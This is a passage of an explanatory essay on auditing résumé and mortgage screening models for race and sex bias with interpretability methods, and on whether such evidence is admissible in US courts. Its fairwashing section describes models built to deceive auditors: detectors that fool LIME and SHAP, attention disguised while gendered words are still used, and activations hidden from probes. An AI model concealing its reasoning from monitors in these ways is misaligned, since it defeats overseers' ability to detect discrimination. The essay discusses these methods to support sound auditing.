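The definition depends on both a program's answers and how it reaches them. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet four conditions they find natural. One condition is that a program that uses race should still count as using it after someone replaces race with a perfect predictor of it. Someone who thinks outcomes are enough to judge a program could reply that if two programs would treat every possible applicant identically, no applicant has reason to complain about one and not the other. The proof therefore matters more to people who already think the reasons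 for a decision can be discriminatory in themselves.

The definition also leaves the final judgment to a person. In a Japanese credit dataset, a model trained without gender relied on whether applicants were jobless. Joblessness had some association with gender, but a lender might justify using it. An income model trained without gender on another dataset began with relationship status, which is much harder to defend because its possible values included "husband" and "wife".

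Datta and colleagues' software works on decision trees and other simple models because it can check every expression in the program. A language model has no expression that means "this applicant is a woman", so auditors have to look for the intermediate quantity among the model's activations. They still need the same two kinds of evidence, association and influence.

### A screener with two numbers

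Suppose that at one layer the screener represents every résumé as a pair of numbers, though real activations contain thousands. The average is (3, 1) for men's résumés and (1, 1) for women's. Greg's résumé gives (2.8, 0.4), and the same résumé under Emily's name gives (1.2, 0.4).

The later layers turn each pair into a score by multiplying the two numbers by fixed weights and adding the results, and the screener answers "yes" if the score is above 1.5. One version, with weights (0.5, 1), gives Greg 0.5 × 2.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.8 and Emily 0.5 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0, so only Greg gets a call. Another version, with weights (0, 1), gives both 0.4, so neither gets a call. The activations are identical in the two versions, but only the first uses the number that differs between Greg and Emily.

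### Probes and group means

To train a probe, the auditor runs résumés labelled by sex through the screener, records the activations, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from them. The usual choice is logistic regression, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, use to find many kinds of concept:

P(man) = σ(w·a + c)

Here a is the activation, w·a means multiplying the matching numbers in w and a and adding the products, and σ converts any number into a probability. Training sets w and c so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Suppose this gives w = (2, 0) and c = −4. For Greg, w·a + c is 2 × 2.8 − 4 = 1.6, which σ converts to 83%. For Emily it is −1.6, or 17%. The auditor then checks the probe's accuracy on résumés left out of training.

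A successful probe shows that the model encodes an attribute, but not that the model uses it, since this probe would be equally accurate on both versions of the screener. A failed probe doesn't prove that the attribute is absent, because the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Casper and colleagues nevertheless see promise in negative results. In their example, a chatbot may pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample conversations. With a résumé screener, a classifier probably could tell an applicant's sex from the activations.

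An auditor may not need every layer. When Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four large language models, the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUC on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. For one of the four models, however, detection kept improving with more layers. The probes did much worse on kinds of lie missing from their training data, so these figures may not hold for a different task, such as inferring applicants' sex from résumés.

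Another way to find an attribute is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. In the example:

(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

Dividing the difference between the group averages by its length, 2, gives the direction u = (1, 0), which here is also the direction of the probe's weights. The product a·u measures how far an activation lies along this direction. It is 2.8 for Greg and 1.2 for Emily. The group averages lie at 3 and 1, so their midpoint is 2. For real models, Karvonen and Marks also divide each number in the difference by its standard deviation so that the most variable numbers don't dominate.

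Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use the model's own output probabilities, rather than human labels, to determine how masculine or feminine each text is. They give the clearest cases more weight and measure everything relative to neutral texts.

A difference in means shows only that the two sets of texts differ along that direction on average. It also reflects anything else that separates them, so if the men's résumés mention engineering more often, the direction will partly represent engineering. Using the same résumés under different names avoids this, but the auditor may then find a direction for names and miss other signs of gender, such as membership in a women's chess club.

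### Activation patching and steering

To test use, the auditor has to change the activations and see what happens to the decision. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy part of its activations from one run into the other. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the standard calculation, which for Emily and Greg would be:

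effect of part k = F(Emily's run with Greg's part k) − F(Emily's run)

F is a measure of the output, such as the score for "yes". Copying Greg's first number into Emily's run changes her numbers from (1.2, 0.4) to (2.8, 0.4). In the first version of the screener, her score rises from 1.0 to 1.8, an effect of 0.8, and her answer changes to "yes". In the second version, the effect is zero. Copying the second number has no effect in either version because it is the same for both applicants.

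Copying all of Greg's activations would reproduce Greg's answer, which the auditor already knows from the paired test. Patching is informative only when the auditor copies a small part of the activations, because it then shows where in the model the relevant difference is. A positive result supports the narrow claim that this part of the model affects the decision for this pair of résumés. Lan and colleagues advise repeating the test with several sets of prompts, since the choice of inputs can change the result.

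Steering doesn't need a second résumé. The auditor adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

a′ = a + λv

Here v is the direction, scaled to a suitable length, and λ sets how far to push and which way. To audit a model for bias, Cyberey and colleagues remove explicit references to sex or race from the test input, move its activation to a neutral point, and try eleven values of λ from −1 to 1. They measure the model's sensitivity to the attribute as the slope of the line that best fits the outputs.

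If v is (1, 0) and the neutral point is 2, then λ = 1 puts an applicant at the men's average and λ = −1 at the women's. If the rest of Greg and Emily's shared résumé stays the same, the first version's score is 0.5 × (2 + λ) + 0.4, or 1.4 + 0.5λ. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.5, and its answer becomes "yes" when λ is above 0.2. The second version gives 0.4 for every λ, so its sensitivity is zero.

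The screener meets Cyberey and colleagues' invariance requirement if its sensitivity is at most a threshold ε. The auditor has to choose ε, and none of the laws discussed so far suggests a value. A sensitivity above ε shows that the model's output depends on the direction over the range tested. If the auditor pushes further along that direction than any real résumé would, the result may describe situations that never arise.

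An auditor can also use steering to check that a model depends on something it should depend on. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, a 2026 analysis of occupational bias, centers on a direction for expertise and also derives one from pairs of résumés that differ in their relevance to the job. Steering along these directions changed the models' hiring rates. An employer might cite such a result to support a claim that its screener is job-related, although it wouldn't replace validation against the later sales of the people hired.

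### Concept erasure and affine editing

Concept erasure removes the attribute from the activation instead of strengthening it. In the simplest method, often called ablation, the auditor subtracts everything that lies along the direction:

a′ = a − (a·u)u

Greg's (2.8, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.4), which lowers his score in the first version of the screener from 1.8 to 0.4. Most of that drop comes from moving his first number well outside the normal range for résumés, about 1 to 3, and is unrelated to his sex. When Karvonen and Marks tried ablation on real models, some could no longer give a valid answer.

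Affine editing avoids this problem by moving the activation to the midpoint m between the two groups:

a′ = a − (a·u − m)u

For Greg, a·u − m is 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, so the edit subtracts 0.8 from his first number and gives (2, 0.4). Emily's first number rises by 0.8, which also gives (2, 0.4).

| | Activation | Score with weights (0.5, 1) | Score with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | (2.8, 0.4) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
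| Emily | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Either, after ablation | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Either, after affine editing | (2, 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With weights (0.5, 1), affine editing lowers Greg's score from 1.8 to 1.4, so the screener used the attribute. With weights (0, 1), his score stays at 0.4, so the screener encoded the attribute but didn't use it. The first conclusion assumes that the direction represents only sex. If it also represents engineering experience, the change in score might reflect experience instead.

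Karvonen and Marks apply the edit at every layer and to every piece of the text, with one direction for race and another for sex. A related method called LEACE makes the two groups' average activations identical, which guarantees that no linear classifier can tell the groups apart, but a more complex classifier, or the model's own later layers, might still recover the attribute.

### Sparse autoencoders

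All the methods so far need the auditor to name the attribute first. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into a large number of features without being told what to look for, and people then try to label them. Its first half, the encoder, calculates:

z = φ(Wa + c)

W and c are numbers set in training, and φ is a function that usually turns small or negative values into zero, so that only a few features are active at once. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activation from z to check that the features haven't lost too much information.

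Suppose the encoder for the two-number screener finds three features: how far the first number is above 2, how far it is below 2, and the size of the second number. Greg's features are (0.8, 0, 0.4) and Emily's are (0, 0.8, 0.4). The auditor might read résumés that activate each feature and label the features "man", "woman" and "sales experience". If the auditor sets Greg's "man" feature to zero and decodes, the result is (2, 0.4), the same activation that affine editing gives, and his score again falls to 1.4 in the first version.

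An active feature shows that the model has detected some pattern, and the label is the auditor's guess about what that pattern is. As with a probe, only an intervention can show that the feature affects the decision. The list of active features appeals to auditors because it may include things nobody thought to test, such as a feature for women's colleges. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature can fail to activate on some examples of its supposed concept, so the auditor should check how many it misses.

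Gao, Wan and colleagues combine several of these methods in a tool called BiasLens, which scores bias without any test cases. They steer a model towards a concept such as "doctor", record which sparse features change, and do the same for "man" and "woman". The score is the difference between two similarities:

bias = |cos(doctor, man) − cos(doctor, woman)|

The cosine is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If the two similarities were 0.6 and 0.2, the bias would be the difference, 0.4. A high score shows that the model associates doctors with one sex more than the other. The score involves no applicants or decisions, so it is evidence about what the model encodes. In a single model, its correlation with conventional measures of bias ranged from 1.00 to −0.94, depending on the measure.

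### A protocol that supporters could endorse

No method here is enough on its own to show that an attribute is present, that the model uses it, and that the finding isn't an artifact of the technique. An audit of the résumé screener could combine the methods in five steps.

1. Run a paired test on the vendor's current model, with enough résumés to detect a gap of the size that matters. The pairs should vary clubs and colleges as well as names, and the auditor should record the probability behind each answer where the vendor allows it.

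2. Train a probe on one set of résumés and test it on others, including some without names. If it can read the applicant's sex, the auditor knows which layers to examine next. If it can't, the audit has found no encoding that this kind of probe can detect.

3. Intervene on the direction, with affine editing to remove the attribute and steering to vary it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) recommends adding steering experiments to standard audit designs for this purpose. The auditor should report how many answers change as well as how far the scores move, because a small change in score may not affect whether anyone gets a call.

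4. Repeat the intervention with placebos. Lan and colleagues recommend scrambling the labels. The auditor shuffles "man" and "woman" at random among the training résumés, calculates a new direction and makes an edit of the same size. If the real edit changes more answers than 990 of 1,000 such placebos, an arbitrary disturbance is an unlikely explanation. Purely random directions are too easy to beat. With 4,096 numbers in each activation, a random direction typically overlaps with the one that determines the decision by only about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%. Directions from scrambled labels follow differences between real résumés, so they make a fairer comparison. A direction for engineering experience would be a useful extra placebo if men and women in the sample differ in it.

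5. Retest in deployment conditions, with the employer's own instructions, job advertisements and cut-off, and again after each update. In the paired tests for *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while every model from 2024 or later favoured women or showed no gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* proposes four checks before deployment: scoring the advertisement's vocabulary, testing the model with different applicant personas, applying the four-fifths rule, and documenting the results for the EU AI Act.

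The paired test and the edit may give conflicting results. If the paired test finds a gap but the edit doesn't change it, the auditor has probably found the wrong direction, or the model represents the attribute in some other way. If the paired test finds nothing but the edit changes many answers, the test may have varied the wrong cue. The auditor can then check what the résumés whose answers changed most have in common. If they mention women's sports teams, the auditor can run a new paired test that swaps "women's rugby" for "men's rugby", which would give a court the kind of evidence it already knows how to assess.

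## The view that internal evidence is not ready to carry legal weight

An auditor who uses an internal finding to design a new paired test can avoid presenting the activations in court. Sceptics think activations should not be used as evidence for now, because an expert who relied on a probe or an edited activation would struggle to show that the method works. Much of the sceptics' case comes from interpretability researchers, who want the methods to succeed but have documented many ways in which they fail.

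### Two accounts of one network

Lan and colleagues begin with a disagreement between two research teams. Both studied small networks that had learned to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a set of objects. One team concluded that the networks represented each permutation as a grid of numbers and multiplied the grids. The other concluded that the networks sorted the permutations into families. Both papers passed peer review. A third team later found that each account was partly right, and that the first two teams' methods differed too much for anyone to compare their results directly.

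A language model is far larger than the models the permutation researchers studied, and there is no known formula for résumé screening to check an explanation against. A judge who hears two opposed experts also can't wait for a third team to investigate. But the permutation researchers were trying to explain a whole calculation, while a discrimination auditor usually wants to know only whether an applicant's sex changes the answer. Two experts could agree on that even if they disagreed about the mechanism.

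### Where the methods go wrong

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, as it did in the second version of the two-number screener. The problem is worse with more powerful probes, because a large enough probe can infer an applicant's sex by combining faint clues that the screener never combines. High accuracy may therefore reflect the probe's ability more than the screener's.

Activation patching tests causation directly, but the result depends on the auditor's choices, including the second input and the metric. If the auditor replaces Emily's name with random letters instead of "Greg", the model may compute activations that no real résumé would produce, and a changed answer may have nothing to do with sex. Lan and colleagues warn that switching the metric between raw scores and probabilities can change which parts of a model look most important.

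Suppose the screener gives each résumé a score, converts it into a probability with the function σ, and answers "yes" if the probability is above 50%. An auditor patches two parts of the model, A and B, on two résumés whose scores start at −0.5 and −5.

| | Score on résumé 1 | Score on résumé 2 | Average rise in score | Average rise in probability | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching part A | −0.5 to 0.5 | stays at −5 | 0.5 | 12.2 points | 1 |
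| Patching part B | stays at −0.5 | −5 to −3 | 1.0 | 2.0 points | 0 |

Part B matters twice as much as part A when measured by the average score, but part A matters six times as much when measured by the average probability. Only part A leads to anyone getting a phone call. The last column comes closest to what a court cares about, but an expert for either side could report a true figure from another column and leave out the rest.

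More than one explanation can also fit the same model equally well. Imagine that parts C and D of the screener each detect that an applicant is a woman, and that the screener lowers her score if either does. One auditor switches off D, finds that C alone still produces the penalty, and names C as the cause. Another does the reverse and names D. Lan and colleagues describe a check called minimality, under which every part k of a proposed explanation E must satisfy:

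mismatch(E without k) > mismatch(E)

Here mismatch measures how much the explanation's behaviour differs from the whole model's. An explanation containing only C passes, because removing C makes the penalty disappear, and the same is true of D. The full explanation, which contains both, fails because removing either one changes nothing. For the same reason, an auditor who switched off only C in the complete model would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that C played no role.

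Both auditors are right that the screener penalises women, so the ambiguity might not matter much to a rejected applicant. It matters more to a vendor that repairs only C and says it has fixed the fault.

Sparse autoencoders have their own problem, called absorption. An auditor might label a feature "woman" after seeing it respond to women's names and pronouns. But if the autoencoder also has a feature for sororities, that feature may carry the information that a sorority member is a woman, and the "woman" feature may not activate on her résumé. Switching off the "woman" feature would then not test whether the model uses her gender. Steering directions can also work less well on unfamiliar inputs, so a direction found on sales résumés may not work well on nursing résumés.

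Orgad and colleagues add that much interpretability research uses small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single word. A screener that answers only "yes" or "no" is unusually close to that set-up, but one that writes out its reasoning first is much further from it, because its answer also depends on the hundreds of words it has already written.

### Fairwashing

An honest auditor can make all these mistakes, but a company might also mislead on purpose. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used "fairwashing" to mean presenting an unfair model as fair through a misleading explanation. They studied surrogates, which are simple rules that imitate a complex model's decisions. Their software searched for surrogates that imitated an unfair model closely but looked fairer.

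Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 125 of each have at least three years of sales experience. The screener accepts all 125 experienced men, 85 of the experienced women and nobody else. The company explains the screener with the rule "accept anyone with three years of experience". The rule matches the screener's decisions for 960 of the 1,000 applicants, or 96%, and differs only for the 40 experienced women whom the screener rejected. The rule would accept 25% of each sex, but a count of the actual decisions gives selection rates of 25% for men and 17% for women.

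Two popular tools for explaining individual decisions, LIME (2016) and the Shapley-value tool SHAP (2017), can also be manipulated. Both run the model on many altered versions of an application, and many of these look unnatural, such as one from a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a company could exploit this by adding a detector for altered applications. The model would discriminate when an application looked real but use some harmless factor when it looked altered, so the tool would report that factor as the reason for the decision. In tests on criminal justice and credit data, LIME was easier to manipulate than SHAP.

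Later researchers made such tools harder to manipulate, partly by generating more realistic alterations. Others found new ways to manipulate them, such as choosing SHAP's comparison group so that a protected attribute seems to matter less. Aïvodji's group reported in 2021 that a fairwashed surrogate can also work for people it was not built to explain, so testing it on new applicants won't necessarily expose it.

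Looking inside the model doesn't fully solve this. Attention weights set how much a language model draws on other words when it processes each word, and some researchers took these weights as a guide to what mattered in a decision. Sharkey and colleagues caution that studying attention can mislead. In one study they cite, Danish Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to give gendered words very little attention while still relying on them to predict people's occupations. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed that activations can also be disguised so that probes fail to flag harmful behaviour.

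A company can also get a flattering explanation without building anything deceptive. If it tries three methods and they disagree, it can publish the most favourable result.

Supporters of white-box access can fairly reply that these tricks are a reason for more access, since anyone who could read the company's code would probably notice Slack's detector. But the possibility of disguise does weaken one use of internal evidence, an employer's claim that a clean internal test proves its screener fair.

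### A steering result under Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party that offers an expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that a 2023 amendment added the standard of proof, "more likely than not," to the rule's text. Many courts had been admitting doubtful testimony and leaving the jury to weigh its reliability.

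Judges assess reliability with the help of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The Supreme Court stressed that judges should apply these factors flexibly.

Suppose an expert reruns a résumé screener on 1,000 women it rejected, each time shifting its internal activations along a direction for sex, from the women's average to the men's. Sixty answers change to "yes", and the expert concludes that the screener rejected those 60 women because of their sex.

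The expert would do best on testability. If the direction represents sex, replacing a women's club with a men's club on a résumé should change the résumé's position along that direction, and the expert can check this. Researchers can also train a screener to penalise women, then see whether the method detects the penalty. Sharkey and colleagues include such purpose-built "model organisms" among the ways to validate an explanation.

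Peer review would help less. Steering has a large published literature, but the two permutation papers also passed review, and no reviewer has examined this expert's work on this employer's screener.

A bigger problem is that steering seems to have no accepted error rate as a test of discrimination. The expert could estimate one by training 100 screeners, half of them with a deliberate penalty for women, and testing them all without knowing which is which. Suppose the method flags 45 of the 50 biased screeners and 5 of the 50 clean ones. Its false positive rate is then 10%, although with only 50 clean screeners the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%.

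Even a 10% error rate can make a flag unreliable. If one in ten commercial screeners penalised women, then among 100 screeners the method would flag 9 of the 10 that did and 9 of the 90 that didn't, so only half of its flags would be correct. A paired test with the usual threshold has a false positive rate of 5%, which would cause the same problem on a smaller scale, but a court would at least know the rate.

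Lan and colleagues write that the field still has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to checking its experiments. An expert who uses steering has to choose the layer, the training résumés, how strongly to steer and how to measure the effect. The other side's expert could make different defensible choices and get a different result.

Whether steering is generally accepted depends on what it is used for. Researchers commonly use it to change what a model does. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark called AxBench, on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. But a method that controls a model poorly might still reveal whether the model uses an attribute, so the benchmark results don't establish whether steering is good evidence. This factor matters most in states such as New York and Illinois, whose courts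 still apply an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), under which general acceptance decides whether novel scientific evidence is admitted.

A federal judge could reasonably admit the statement that 60 answers changed, because it describes an experiment the other side can repeat. The judge could still exclude the conclusion that sex was the reason for 60 rejections, which depends on the direction representing sex and nothing else. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too wide. But the Court had also written in *Daubert* that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the usual ways to attack shaky but admissible testimony.

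Judges decide Title VII disparate-impact claims without a jury, and they tend to apply Rule 702 less strictly when they will weigh the evidence themselves. Disparate-treatment claims for damages can go to a jury, where a striking experiment on a model's activations could be most misleading.

There is no well-known ruling on whether a probe or steering result is admissible to prove discrimination. Such a ruling might be slow to come, since a claimant with enough access to run these tests will often also have emails, documentation and selection rates to rely on.

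### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 also covers any AI tool the expert uses. Interpretability researchers often have a language model label the features of a sparse autoencoder, and an expert who relied on those labels would have to show that the labelling was reliable. The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. Judge Furman's committee worries about a witness who merely "pressed the button" and presents an AI system's output without knowing how the system works.

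An employer's recruiter might testify that the screener, when asked, gave lack of sales experience as the reason it rejected Emily. Perhaps nobody in the courtroom would know whether that explanation was true.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. The rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

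Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others doubted that the problem existed yet. In hearing testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law as of January 2026 and finding no example of a party trying to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert.

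On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its redraft covers "artificial intelligence" evidence instead of "machine-generated" evidence, adds a notice requirement, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. An accompanying draft note lists matters for judges to consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it.

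The note also argues that when nobody can explain a system, a court should in most cases find that its reliability has not been shown. An expert may overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and proving, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This exception would favour people who think outcomes are enough, because a party could establish a model's reliability from its results without explaining its internal mechanism.

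The redraft may never become law. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

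The law professor Jeffrey Bellin suggests another solution in an article whose abstract appears in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Courts generally don't let witnesses repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI. The recruiter's account of the screener's explanation would then be hearsay, which a judge could admit only under an exception. Furman's committee had thought hearsay was a poor fit because the remedy for it is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

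### Models simple enough to read

In a widely cited 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead, which would avoid much of this trouble. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define interpretable models as transparent in how they work, so that nobody needs to analyse them afterwards. A short decision tree is an example.

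Rudin mainly argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and the company could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which ones. She also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in meaningful fields such as age or number of past offences.

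Her best-known example is a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial risk score that ProPublica had investigated. The first rule uses sex explicitly, so an auditor can see this without a probe, and a judge can go straight to whether the law permits it.

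A readable model can still be unfair. An employer's scorecard might deduct five points for a career break, and more women than men might lose those points. But the claimant could immediately identify the specific practice and measure its effect. She might also propose a readable model as a less discriminatory alternative, if it picked equally good salespeople with a smaller gap between men and women.

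The proposal is much harder to apply to a language model. Résumés are free text, and a screener's main attraction is that it can recognise relevant experience in wording that no programmer anticipated. Nobody knows how to write that ability down as a short list of rules. Researchers are trying to build language models whose parts are easier to separate, but an employer that rents a commercial model has to accept its existing design.

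An employer could compromise by using the language model only to fill in a form. The model would record each applicant's years of sales experience, driving licence and languages, and a simple scorecard would make the decision. Sharkey and colleagues list a related design, the concept-bottleneck model, as an active area of research. Bias could still enter when the model fills in the form, for example if it credited Greg with four years of experience and Emily with three on the same résumé. An auditor could catch that error by comparing the form with the résumé, but could not check a single overall judgment that Greg is the stronger candidate in the same way.

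### What better procedure can fix

Supporters of internal methods accept many of these criticisms and argue that stricter procedures can answer them. Placebo tests are a useful precedent. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture an image classifier supposedly relied on. They randomised the classifiers' weights, which destroyed what the classifiers had learned, and some of the methods still produced similar highlights. Those highlights therefore couldn't have been showing what had been learned.

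Scrambled-label placebos apply the same idea to the résumé screener, but a steering effect that exceeds theirs is evidence about only one direction in one model. *Daubert*'s error rate is how often the whole procedure goes wrong, and estimating it would require testing the procedure on many screeners with known faults.

A published protocol would limit an auditor's freedom to choose a convenient result. An auditor who had committed in advance to counting changed answers could not switch to average scores and declare part B more important than part A. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines on an open platform that collects replications, failed experiments and criticism, much as medicine developed the GRADE framework for rating the quality of evidence. They also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on such a system until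 researchers have tested and refined it. An expert testifying today could follow their advice but could not cite an established protocol.

Agreement between two methods can be weak evidence when both rely on the same data. If an auditor derives a probe and a difference in group means from the same résumés, both may pick up engineering experience instead of the trait the auditor meant to measure, and their agreement would show only that they share a fault. It would be stronger evidence if an edit based on names predicted which answers would change in a separate paired test on clubs and colleges, because an error in one would be less likely to reappear in the other.

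Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether people can act on it successfully. They argue that a practical result is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour rather than an artefact of the analysis. If a vendor removed the supposed sex direction and the gap between men's and women's selection rates narrowed on new résumés, while a placebo edit left it unchanged, a prediction based on the internal account would have proved correct. A judge could follow that test without understanding the activations, but the most persuasive part of the expert's evidence would then be a comparison of outcomes.

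## Whether a model that encodes race or sex also uses it

Some models show no gap in outcomes even though their activations differ clearly by race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England, describes a language model that approved mortgages for Black and White applicants at almost exactly the same rate. The researchers could still reverse nearly all of a sample of its approvals by pushing its activations along a direction for race. They conclude that auditing outputs alone is insufficient. That conclusion is sound only if the model's decisions depend on that direction, either now or under plausible future conditions.

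### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 typically Black and 15 typically White names. They gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer Google model with public weights, and restricted its answers to "A" for approve and "B" for deny.

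Gemma approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its answers differed in 22 of the 1,500 pairs. It approved only the White-named applicant in 12 of these and only the Black-named applicant in the other 10, a difference far from significant (p = 0.83). The 95% interval for the gap runs from about half a percentage point in favour of Black names to three-quarters of a point in favour of White names, so a vendor who had to prove a gap of less than one point would have passed. The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence, as its score for "A" minus its score for "B", and names made no significant difference to that either.

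Tripathy and Buckmann then looked at the activations at the end of each application, where the model produces its answer. At every layer, they subtracted the average activation for White names from the average for Black names. The length of this difference vector grew from nearly zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as the model amplifying the applicant's race, learning to ignore it, and finally suppressing it as a fail-safe.

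The lengths alone don't support all of that. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks, so much of its growth may just reflect activations getting larger overall. The drop at the end could come from rescaling, since language models usually rescale all their activations in a last step before predicting a word. The activations for paired applications also pointed in slightly less similar directions in the final layer than in earlier ones, which would be surprising if the model were erasing the difference there.

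Gemma certainly encodes something about the names. The difference vector was much longer between names of different races than between names within one race, so it isn't just the result of swapping any name for any other.

### Pushing the activations

To test whether the encoding affects decisions, the researchers used 100 of the pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 of the White-named applicants and 31 of the Black-named ones. They steered the model on the 32 approved White-named applicants by adding the difference vector, multiplied by 5 to 40, to its activations. In layers 18 to 24, a multiple of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering in the early or late layers had little effect.

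Pushing approved Black-named applicants towards the White average changed far fewer decisions, and pushing denied applicants in either direction produced no significant number of approvals. The other two models, which had also passed the paired test, responded differently. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on Black-named applicants and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering didn't reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the model put less than half its probability on "A" and "B" combined, which suggests that steering had broken its ability to answer the question.

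The vector is defined as the average difference between the model's activations for Black-named and White-named applications, and its size is about 1% of an activation's. Multiplying it by 40 therefore shifts an activation by about 40% of its size, a much larger shift than any change of name would produce.

In a sense, the researchers had already tested the vector at its natural size by swapping names. Replacing a White name with a Black one shifts the activations by one copy of the vector on average, and the approval rate barely moved across 1,500 swaps. That is good evidence that Gemma doesn't use the difference when it answers this prompt about these applicants. The steering result shows that someone could make Gemma use it, or at least make it deny loans, by forcing its activations into a state that the applications never produced.

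The placebo test was meant to rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would cause denials. Steering with the within-race vectors reversed far fewer approvals, but those vectors were much shorter, and Tripathy and Buckmann don't describe rescaling them to match. If a placebo vector is a fifth as long as the real one, adding forty copies of it creates only as large a disturbance as adding eight copies of the real one. The same problem affects another test, in which they added the vector from layer 46 at layer 24. Ten copies reversed all 32 approvals, more than ten copies of layer 24's own vector did. They took this as a sign that the later vector carries a stronger racial signal, but it may simply be longer.

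The asymmetry is better evidence for them. If any large push led to denials, an equally large push towards the White average should have caused many too. It didn't, so something about the direction matters. That still might not be race as the model ordinarily uses it, as a small change to the two-number screener shows.

### A screener that ignores sex and fails the steering test

We can add one part to the version of the screener that doesn't use the first number and outputs "yes" when the second is above 1.5. If the first number falls below −5, the new part subtracts the shortfall from the score. No real résumé comes near −5, so this part never changes a real résumé's score.

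A male applicant has the activations (2.8, 2.0). The difference between the women's and men's averages is (−2, 0). For the placebo, an auditor compares two sets of men's names and gets a much shorter vector, (−0.1, 0).

| Push | First number | Amount subtracted | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1 × difference, towards women | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 40 × difference, towards women | −77.2 | 72.2 | −70.2 | No |
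| 40 × difference, towards men | 82.8 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 40 × placebo | −1.2 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |

This screener treats every real man and woman alike. It also reproduces the main pattern found in Gemma. Its decisions are equal in the paired test, a large push in one direction reverses the decision, the same push in the opposite direction does not, and the placebo has no effect. If the auditor scaled the placebo vector up to the length of the real one, the placebo would also turn the "yes" into a "no".

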